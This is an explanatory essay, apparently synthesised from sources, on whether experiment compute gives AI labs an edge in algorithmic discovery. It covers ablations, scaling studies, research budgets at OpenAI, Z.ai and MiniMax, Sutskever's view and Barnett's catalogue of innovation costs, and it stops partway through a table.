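# Experiment compute and algorithmic discovery in AI labs

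## How AI labs turn compute into better algorithms

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use computing power, or compute, both to train the models they release and to find better ways to train future ones. The run that produces a released model is the *final training run*. *Experiment compute* is the compute a lab uses for research, including testing ideas, generating training data, and training models that nobody outside the lab will use. Engineers measure compute in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation, and $10^{25}$ FLOP is a realistic order of magnitude for the final training run of a leading model.

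A few labs have far more chips than everyone else. Since experiments need chips, some researchers conclude that the lab with the most compute will also find the best training methods, which would extend its lead. Others point to important ideas that came from teams with little hardware, and to how fast rivals copy whatever works. The open questions are whether a lead in compute also produces a lead in algorithms and, if so, whether the lead in algorithms lasts. *Compute-rich* labs are those with about as much compute as the leaders, and *compute-poor* labs are those with a tenth of that or less.

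### Compute, algorithms and data

Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two ways of making a model more capable. A lab can use more compute, which means training a larger model on more data, or it can use a more efficient algorithm. "Algorithm" here means the whole method of building and training the model, including the design of the neural network, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network's weights after each batch of text), and the schedule that sets how large those adjustments are.

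Better data is another source of progress, and it is easy to mistake for better algorithms because it also produces a better model from the same number of FLOP. Labs filter web pages, change the mix of sources and write synthetic text aimed at particular skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, groups algorithms and data together as "software" and suspects that data accounts for most of the improvement. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a larger gain from data than from model recipes between 2019 and 2025. Data and algorithms belong together in a discussion of experiments because a researcher with a new text filter also has to train models, in this case on the filtered text, to find out whether it helps.

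Better software multiplies the effect of a lab's compute. If a new training recipe is three times as efficient as the old one, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP produces the model that the old recipe would have produced with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI calls this larger number the lab's *effective compute*. A lab can therefore use a better recipe to make up for having fewer chips, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a lab that didn't improve its methods for a year would need roughly six times the compute to keep up with its rivals.

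Final training runs may be smaller than outsiders assume. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it. If Kaplan is right, a compute-rich lab owes much of its advantage to work outside the final run.

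### From idea to final run

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes how researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Labs need both, because an untested idea may be wrong and compute is of little use without ideas to test. Labs publish little about their internal procedures, but the usual approach is to test an idea with a small amount of compute and run a larger test only if the first goes well. Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, explains in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs, and that the aim is to reduce uncertainty before the lab commits the compute.

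Suppose the idea is a *mixture of experts*. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the Transformer. In an ordinary ("dense") Transformer, every word passes through the whole network. A mixture of experts sends each word through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so the model can hold more parameters without doing more arithmetic per word.

The test that takes the least compute is an *ablation*, an experiment that adds, removes or changes one component of the recipe and measures the effect. The researcher trains two small models that differ only in that component and compares their loss, a measure of how badly each predicts text it has not seen. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed several standard components of language models one at a time and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach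 a fixed loss.

An ablation shows whether an idea works at all and roughly how much it helps a small model. It is a poor guide to the combined effect of several ideas in the same model. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes between an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, and a modern Transformer, and got 21.7×, but the changes together gave 7.9×. A new method can also lose simply because the researcher kept a learning rate that suited the old one. For years researchers considered SGD, a simple optimizer, inherently worse than the more elaborate Adam for training Transformers, but a later comparison with better settings found only a very small gap.

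The small size of ablation experiments is the limitation that matters most for the dispute about compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some methods barely help small models, or even harm them, and are useful only in larger ones. A lab that drops every idea with weak results in a small ablation will drop these methods too.

Ideas that survive go into a *scaling study*, a set of runs at several sizes from which researchers predict how the method will perform at a larger one. They fit a curve to the results, usually of the form

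$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the training compute, $E$ a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $\alpha$ the rate at which the rest of the loss shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and to LSTMs of similar size, with the learning rate tuned across sizes. The comparison shows whether the gap between old and new methods stays the same or widens.

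A scaling study cannot show directly whether the curve keeps its shape beyond the study's largest run. The best-known failure is a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, which gave a rule for dividing a growing budget between a larger model and more text, but recommended too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original models and partly to how the study counted parameters and warmed up its training runs. Although the study was careful, labs following it could still have trained very large models on too little text.

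A *near-frontier experiment* shortens the extrapolation by using a sizeable fraction, say 1% or more, of the compute in the largest current training runs. At that size, a mixture of experts runs into the problems of real training, including thousands of chips that must exchange data and instabilities that may never appear in a small model. But a lab has enough compute for only a handful of these runs, so it will be tempted to put several new components into each. It then cannot easily tell which of them caused the improvement. Moskovitz complains more generally that too many variables are always changing at once and that controlled experiments are hard.

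The final training run shows how good the finished model is, but it measures the contribution of any single method less well than the ablation did, because no lab is likely to train a second full-size model just to see how it would do without the mixture of experts. Researchers can still check their forecasts against it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text.

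Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, according to figures relayed by 机器之心, while their scores on Anthropic's combined capability index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Labs therefore need separate experiments to test reinforcement learning methods.

### What the experiments cost

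Small tests are cheap one at a time, but a lab runs many of them. The following budget is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Stage | Ideas tested | Cost of each test, as a share of the final run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 200 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Scaling study | 40 | 1% | 40% |
| Near-frontier experiment | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| All experiments | | | 110% |

Together, the experiments use more compute than the final run they prepare for. Nearly half of that compute goes to the five ideas that remain after the lab has rejected the other 195. The count excludes synthetic data, failed jobs and models that the lab trains but never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at the three companies it examined, and points out that research runs keep chips less busy than final runs do. A budget in FLOP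 therefore understates how much chip time the experiments use. Published figures can also leave the experiments out entirely. For example, the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its V3 model cover only the final run.

A compute-poor lab with a tenth of this budget, equal to 11% of the rich lab's final run, could run either 110 of the ablations, 11 scaling studies, or one near-frontier experiment with a little left over. It could also test all 200 ideas in the same three rounds, with each run a tenth of the size. If a method that wins at that size also wins at full size, this is the sensible choice and the poor lab loses very little. If rankings change with size, it will sometimes pick the wrong ideas.

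### Measuring an improvement

Researchers measure an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute. Method B has gain $f(C)$ over method A if B with compute $C/f(C)$ performs as well as A with compute $C$.

In the simplest case, $f$ is a constant. A method with a gain of 2 then halves the compute needed for any model, small or large. If the gain instead changes with the size of the run, usually by growing, the method is a *scale-dependent innovation*. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a mixture of experts has a gain over a dense model of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 at $10^{25}$. The table compares this example with a constant gain of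 2. The values between Davidson's two points are interpolated, assuming that the gain grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute needed with a constant gain of 2 | Growing gain | Compute needed with the growing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | $5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1.1 | $9.1 \times 10^{19}$ |
| $10^{22}$ | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.8 | $5.4 \times 10^{21}$ |
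| $10^{23}$ | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | 2.4 | $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.1 | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| $10^{25}$ | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.0 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

At $10^{20}$ FLOP the constant method looks much better. The two are equally good at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and at $10^{25}$ the mixture of experts is twice as good. A lab that chose between them based on an ablation at $10^{20}$ or even $10^{22}$ FLOP would pick the wrong one for a final run of $10^{25}$.

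The curves from the scaling study explain where such growth comes from. Let method A follow $E + a\,C^{-\alpha}$ and method B follow $E + b\,C^{-\beta}$. Setting the loss of B at compute $C/f(C)$ equal to the loss of A at compute $C$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows without limit as compute grows, as long as the curves hold. Exponents as close as 0.080 and 0.090 are enough to produce roughly the growth in the table, so small errors in a fitted exponent lead to large errors in a forecast.

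Some real algorithmic improvements also give gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM as 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. The gains from most of the smaller changes they tested barely changed with scale.

Any such number depends on which older method is used for comparison. The gain from a mixture of experts over LSTMs keeps growing with compute, but Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2× gain over a dense Transformer. Davidson gives a growing figure for that second comparison, but as an illustration. Some improvements barely affect this measure. Flash Attention, a faster way to run one of the Transformer's main operations, saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, and some normalization methods are valuable mainly because they keep training from going wrong.

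### Inventing, confirming and profiting

People who say that algorithmic progress needs compute may mean that labs need experiments to invent a method, to confirm that it works at scale, or to profit from it. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

Inventing a method means having the idea and seeing some first sign that it works. A mixture of experts could start as a sketch on a whiteboard followed by a run on a few chips. It could also start with something odd that researchers noticed in a very large model, in which case only people with access to such a model could have had the idea. A list of important ideas from small teams is good evidence about which origin has been more common.

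The same list is much weaker evidence about what it takes to confirm that a method works. Whether confirmation takes large runs depends on $f(C)$. A modest experiment is enough if the gain is constant, but if the gain grows with compute, a small test may give no reason to continue. A small team may well have invented a method that nobody had reason to believe in until a larger lab tried it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute can make it harder to discover efficiency gains as well as to use them.

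A lab benefits from a better algorithm only by using it in a final training run. Suppose the mixture of experts in the table is public knowledge and everyone accepts the numbers. A lab that would have used $10^{25}$ FLOP on a dense model then cuts its compute by a factor of 4, and a lab that would have used $10^{24}$ FLOP cuts its compute by a factor of 3.1. The larger lab gains more from the same published idea, no matter who discovered it.

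The distinction also affects how long a lead lasts. An idea and the knowledge that it works at scale are both information that can reach rivals through papers, new hires or close study of a released model. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. In the illustrative budget, the leader used 110% of a final run's compute to find out which few of 200 ideas to adopt. A follower that learned which ones worked might need only a single check, using 10%, but it would still have to find the chips for its own final run.

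## The case that experiment compute drives discovery

The follower in this example needs only one check because another lab has already run the tests that failed. Some researchers think the compute needed for such tests determines who makes discoveries. In their view, a lab finds better methods by trying many ideas, most of which fail, and its chips determine how many it can try and at what scale. A lab with ten times the compute would then find more improvements, including some that no small test could reveal.

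### More ideas than tests

The argument depends on labs having more ideas than they can test. A researcher may think of a new way to filter training text and have an AI system write the code within a day, but the training runs needed to test the filter could occupy hundreds of chips for a week.

Suppose one idea in 40 is a real improvement and nobody can tell in advance which. A lab that tests 200 ideas will find five improvements on average, and a lab that tests 20 will find half of one. With ten times the compute, the first lab makes ten times as many discoveries. This advantage shrinks if researchers can guess which ideas are good, because the lab with less compute will then test its 20 most promising ones. It also shrinks if the lab with more compute runs out of good ideas before it has used all its compute.

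Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued an early version of this view in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He imagined millions of AI systems doing AI research and named limited compute for experiments as a main obstacle. A million times more research effort wouldn't make progress a million times faster if everyone had to share the same chips. But he didn't think the obstacle was decisive, because he expected AI researchers to choose their experiments better and waste fewer runs on bugs. He expected them to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. His essay supports the premise that compute for experiments is scarce more than the conclusion that the lab with the largest cluster will discover the most.

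Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development use the same premise. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6× as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15× or 1.2× as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of researchers' work, and faster engineers still need compute for their experiments. Algorithmic progress also makes up only about 60% to 80% of all AI progress in this estimate, which implies that algorithmic progress became about 1.2× to 1.3× as fast.

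Tadepalli applies the argument to Anthropic. He starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company. METR attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips as well, and that some of the credit belongs to the chips. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which $L$ is research labor, whether human or AI, and $C$ is research compute:

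$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast. If Anthropic increased both by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. The share that METR attributes to AI then falls from 80% to 44%.

The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the compute used to serve customers, so research compute may have grown faster or more slowly. Outsiders can't easily check METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that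 METR found most informative.

### What people in the labs report

A comment by one Anthropic researcher supports only part of the argument. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article that an AI model wrote about Tadepalli's post, relays the researcher's comment that staff are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." This supports the claim that compute is a limit, but ideas are also on the list, and the argument assumes they are plentiful. The article also reports, second-hand, that METR expected no significant shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months, and that Tadepalli replies that Anthropic can avoid a shortage by adding compute, which a poorer lab couldn't do.

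Anthropic expects compute to matter more as AI takes over the labor. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that leads, "given enough compute", to an AI system that designs its own successor. The news site The Decoder summarizes three scenarios from the company, and in the most extreme one only compute limits the pace of progress. Anthropic hasn't reached that point, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

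The clearest complaints come from Chinese labs, which have fewer chips. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's development of its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs devote a great deal of compute to next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to meet existing needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI (Z.ai) as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

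Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, heard similar worries when he visited Chinese labs in April 2026. 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026) reports that most of the teams train on Nvidia chips because Huawei's are good enough only for running finished models. The teams have far less total compute than the leading American companies, which limits how many new architectures they can try.

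Such remarks are good evidence that researchers want more compute and that a shortage makes them drop experiments. They don't show how many discoveries the dropped experiments would have produced. The speakers also have reasons to stress compute. A shortage explains a Chinese lab's lag without blaming its researchers, and a need for more compute helps an American company justify its spending to investors.

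### Where research budgets go

Budgets are stronger evidence than interviews, because a lab that spends money on experiments can't spend it on anything else. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute as part of going public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI.

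The Chinese companies' filings didn't give the cost of final training runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the models. For each released model, they took the number of FLOP used in training and converted it into dollars:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for an Nvidia H800 chip. At 25% and $2, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP costs about $2.2 million. Across the two ranges, the cost runs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain values to see how much the result could vary. Because a lab pays for research months before a release, they matched each spending period with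 models released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The shares measure spending, and final runs get more FLOP per dollar. If OpenAI's other research kept chips half as busy as its final runs did, final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP. A smaller problem is that Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware the company owns. Another is that the study gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make final runs more expensive. Still, the gap is wide enough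 that final runs would probably remain the smaller share.

The rest of the money paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, which can be very large, as well as for testing ideas. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had three unreleased models between August and November 2026. The last of them scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. Denain and Wu's method would count a model like this as research until its release, although it is more like a product than an ablation.

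Heavy spending doesn't prove need either. A lab that buys chips for a final run may fill them with low-value experiments the rest of the year rather than leave them idle. This explanation works less well for the two Chinese companies. MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai rents most of it, so they could have saved money by running fewer experiments. Their managers evidently thought the experiments were worth the price. But a budget shows only what managers expected from the last dollar they spent, and a lab with half the money might have made most of the same discoveries.

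Denain and Wu also used the figures to test whether followers need fewer experiments. A company that can learn what works from its rivals should be able to put a larger share of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would have given it a lot to learn from. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

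Three companies are too few to settle the question, and MiniMax's share may be higher than the others' because of its choice of products rather than what it learned from rivals. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run compute, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's, although that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them.

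Similar shares also amount to very different sums. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside final runs, and Z.ai spent about $190 million, one twenty-fourth as much. If discoveries depended only on the number of experiments, Z.ai would have found very little by comparison. Z.ai still released competitive models, which suggests that it learned from others, chose its experiments well, or both, but we can't tell which from the budgets.

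Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that about 6% of the company's AI research compute went to safety research in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. Within the research that AI carries out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capabilities, and notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. The figures don't show how the other 94% divides between experiments and final runs, so they can't extend Denain and Wu's comparison to a fourth company.

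The same publication indirectly supports the compute view. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A company can get more AI labor by running more copies of a model, but both the copies and the experiments they propose need chips. Anthropic tracks compute partly because outsiders can check it, and describes it as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

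### Small training runs at a large lab

Both sides can cite Kaplan's article of December 2026. He gives the figure of $10^{26}$ FLOP and describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource", but he also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. His colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made similar points the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow.

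People who think good ideas need little compute can cite the size of the runs as evidence. If better methods matter more than larger runs, a lab with excellent researchers but fewer chips could stay close to the frontier. Under Denain and Wu's mid-range assumptions, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would cost about $22 million, which even MiniMax could afford.

The compute side replies that the better methods came out of a very large research budget. On the same assumptions, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $220 million, roughly 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Ten such runs in one quarter would still leave more than three quarters of the money. A small final run is therefore compatible with a very large number of experiments, though Anthropic hasn't published how much of its spending went to research and how much to serving customers.

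Kaplan's two statements are compatible because one concerns the source of recent gains and the other the resources that research needs. Neither shows what the same researchers would have found with a tenth of the chips, and no one at Anthropic has had to work under that limit recently. "Most important resource" may also refer to more than discovery. A lab that already knew the best recipe would still need compute for synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so Kaplan could be right about compute even if finding the recipe took very little of it.

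In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that saying "most" Claude models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP means the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Those models also had some of the lowest pretraining losses of the year. Larger runs may therefore explain part of the improvement in the top models, although Anthropic says that some models below $10^{26}$ FLOP also advanced the frontier.

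McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it has no access to their data. OpenAI spent more on compute in 2025 than Anthropic did, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic is right, the company with more compute didn't have the better methods, which is evidence against the simplest version of the compute view. Similarly, Ho thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A lab may need a lot of compute to be among the leaders in algorithms, but compute doesn't seem to determine how the leaders rank.

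### Where the major inventions came from

Ho also argues from history. OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute than most of the field, developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size and training, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho concludes that compute-poor labs are unlikely to out-invent compute-rich ones and that the reverse is more likely. He adds that compute-rich labs gain more from scale-dependent innovations.

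Of the three inventions, scaling laws support the argument best, because nobody can discover how loss changes across a wide range of model sizes without training models across that range. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, for its 2022 correction of the earlier scaling rule. A university group could hardly have paid for that study, though it could have proposed it.

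Reasoning models are a less certain case. Reinforcement learning works well only if the model it starts from already solves some of the problems, and few labs had such a model when OpenAI began, so OpenAI had an advantage that came from compute. But Ho notes that several other labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute than OpenAI had used. This is weak evidence of how much compute the first discovery required, because these labs already knew that the approach worked.

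Google's researchers could test the Transformer on translation using models of modest size. Showing that it would keep improving as language models grew to billions of parameters took far more compute, and OpenAI did much of that work. Ho's example, "modern Transformer-based LLMs", includes both the invention and the scaling, but only the scaling clearly needed a compute-rich lab.

Counting famous inventions also favors rich labs because an idea often becomes famous when someone uses it in a large, successful model. The lab that makes a small team's idea work at scale may therefore get most of the credit. Ho's list would then show who could confirm and use ideas rather than who had them.

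The most serious objection is that the same labs had the best researchers. Ho accepts that they probably did and uses the point to argue that compute-poor labs have no advantage in talent. Rich labs can hire people away from competitors and pay junior researchers more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one even after adjusting for the cost of living. Any invention from OpenAI could therefore be the result of its compute, its researchers or the money that paid for both.

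A lab's talent depends partly on its compute, because good researchers want chips to work with. When Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for Meta's new superintelligence lab in July 2025, he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". If such offers work, a large cluster leads to discoveries partly by attracting the people who make them. A rival with fewer chips could then compete for those people by offering higher pay or more freedom, but this wouldn't replace the experiments it lacked the chips to run.

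Scarce compute can even help discovery. Ho suggests that compute-poor labs have more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a lab with very large training runs loses more when one fails and may prefer proven methods. He still expects compute-rich labs to have the advantage, but admits that his evidence is limited. A better test would compare equally good researchers with different amounts of compute. Researchers do move between compute-rich and compute-poor labs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral or from universities to industry, but their pay, colleagues and access to unpublished results change along with their compute.

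## The case that good ideas need little compute

People who doubt that more compute leads to more discoveries usually point out that the experiments behind famous ideas were small. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, made this argument in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company with much less money than OpenAI, so he has an interest in the argument being right.

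### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into two periods. From about 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many things to see what worked. From 2020 to 2025, they mostly scaled up a single recipe, pretraining. Companies saw this as a low-risk investment because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, whereas a research team might find nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He therefore thinks the field needs new ideas again, and says it has "more companies than ideas by quite a bit."

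He also thinks researchers can test such ideas on modest hardware. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that he co-authored and that helped start the boom in neural networks, used two graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI models train). The Transformer used between 8 and 64, which he compares to about two of today's. If anything, his estimate is too high, because 64 of the Nvidia P100s that Google used for the Transformer are together slower than one of Nvidia's later H100s. A P100 has a peak speed of about 10 trillion operations per second, and an H100 has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion.

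Sutskever says that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could run only tiny demonstrations, which convinced no one. He thinks that compute limits discovery up to some threshold, and that the field has now passed it. He still accepts that building the best system takes much more compute, and that compute becomes one of the main differences between companies when they all work within the same paradigm. He also agrees with Patel's suggestion that the Transformer became the standard design only because people validated it with more and more compute.

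Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, has a research budget closer to its rivals' than it looks, because larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products. Patel countered with public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said OpenAI has to divide this money among many projects.

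For a single idea, he could be right. If OpenAI divided $5 billion equally among 20 lines of research, each would get $250 million a year, and SSI could match that on one or two of its own. The comparison gets worse for SSI if its first ideas fail, or if OpenAI moves money from the other 19 lines to one that shows promising results.

Later in the interview, Sutskever gave what may be a better answer to the question about the 50 ideas. He relies on a "top-down belief" about how AI ought to work, drawn partly from the brain, and he keeps to it even when an experiment contradicts it, because the cause may be a bug. A researcher whose beliefs are usually right needs fewer tests for each discovery. But the same stubbornness makes a researcher with a wrong belief pursue it for longer, and researchers can only find out which beliefs are right by testing them.

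SSI has since decided it wants more chips. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to its newest systems, which would increase SSI's compute by an order of magnitude. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects this to take less than 12 months. Sutskever said that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up." This fits the view that a small experiment can produce an idea but a large one is needed to develop it, though it's harder to square with his statement eight months earlier that SSI already had enough compute to convince itself and anyone else that its approach was correct. Outsiders can't yet judge the results. By late August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion but hadn't unveiled a product, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026).

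### What the Transformer paper cost

The number of chips says little about the size of an experiment unless we also know how long they ran. For the Transformer, the original paper gives both. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained their models on one machine with eight P100s. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up all the training runs in the paper, including the ablations, and got about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. An H100 with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and a utilization of 40% would need

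$$\frac{4 \times 10^{19}}{0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 10^5 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 28 hours.

Barnett's total may be too low. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that a run took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for the smaller model and $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ for the larger. They report results for both models on two language pairs, and those four runs alone total $5.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the speed of the chips. The difference hardly matters here, since even three times Barnett's total would take a single H100 less than four days.

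The smaller Transformer also beat the best earlier system at English-to-German translation. It scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The earlier system, which combined several models, scored 26.4 and took 23 times as much compute to train. Anyone with one good machine could have seen the advantage. Many useful methods give much weaker results in small models, so the Transformer is a favorable example for Sutskever's argument.

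"Attention Is All You Need" doesn't report every run. A note in the paper credits Niki Parmar, one of its authors, with evaluating "countless model variants." If the unpublished runs took 100 times as much compute as the published ones, the total would be about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in two weeks. The Transformer therefore took little compute by today's standards, even if the published figures leave out nearly all of it. But it came from Google, and a group with little compute might not have had the idea at all.

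### Barnett's catalogue

To find out whether the Transformer is typical, Barnett repeated the calculation for 36 pretraining innovations. He presented the results as initial work at a workshop in July 2025. He chose methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and traced them back through the earlier models these two build on. This is a better test than a list of famous papers because many highly cited methods are never used in a leading model.

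For each innovation, Barnett estimated the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, then added up the estimates. Some authors gave him figures privately. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips at once but only for a short time. The table lists a few of his totals, with the time that eight H100s would take at 40% utilization.

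| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into common fragments) | 2015 | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 3.5 hours |
| SwiGLU (changes a part of each Transformer layer) | 2020 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 2 days |
| Grouped-query attention (saves memory when a model runs) | 2023 | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 7 days |
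| DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and text | 2022 | $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction (trains a model to predict several words ahead) | 2024 | $3.85 \times 10^{23}$ | 3.8 years |

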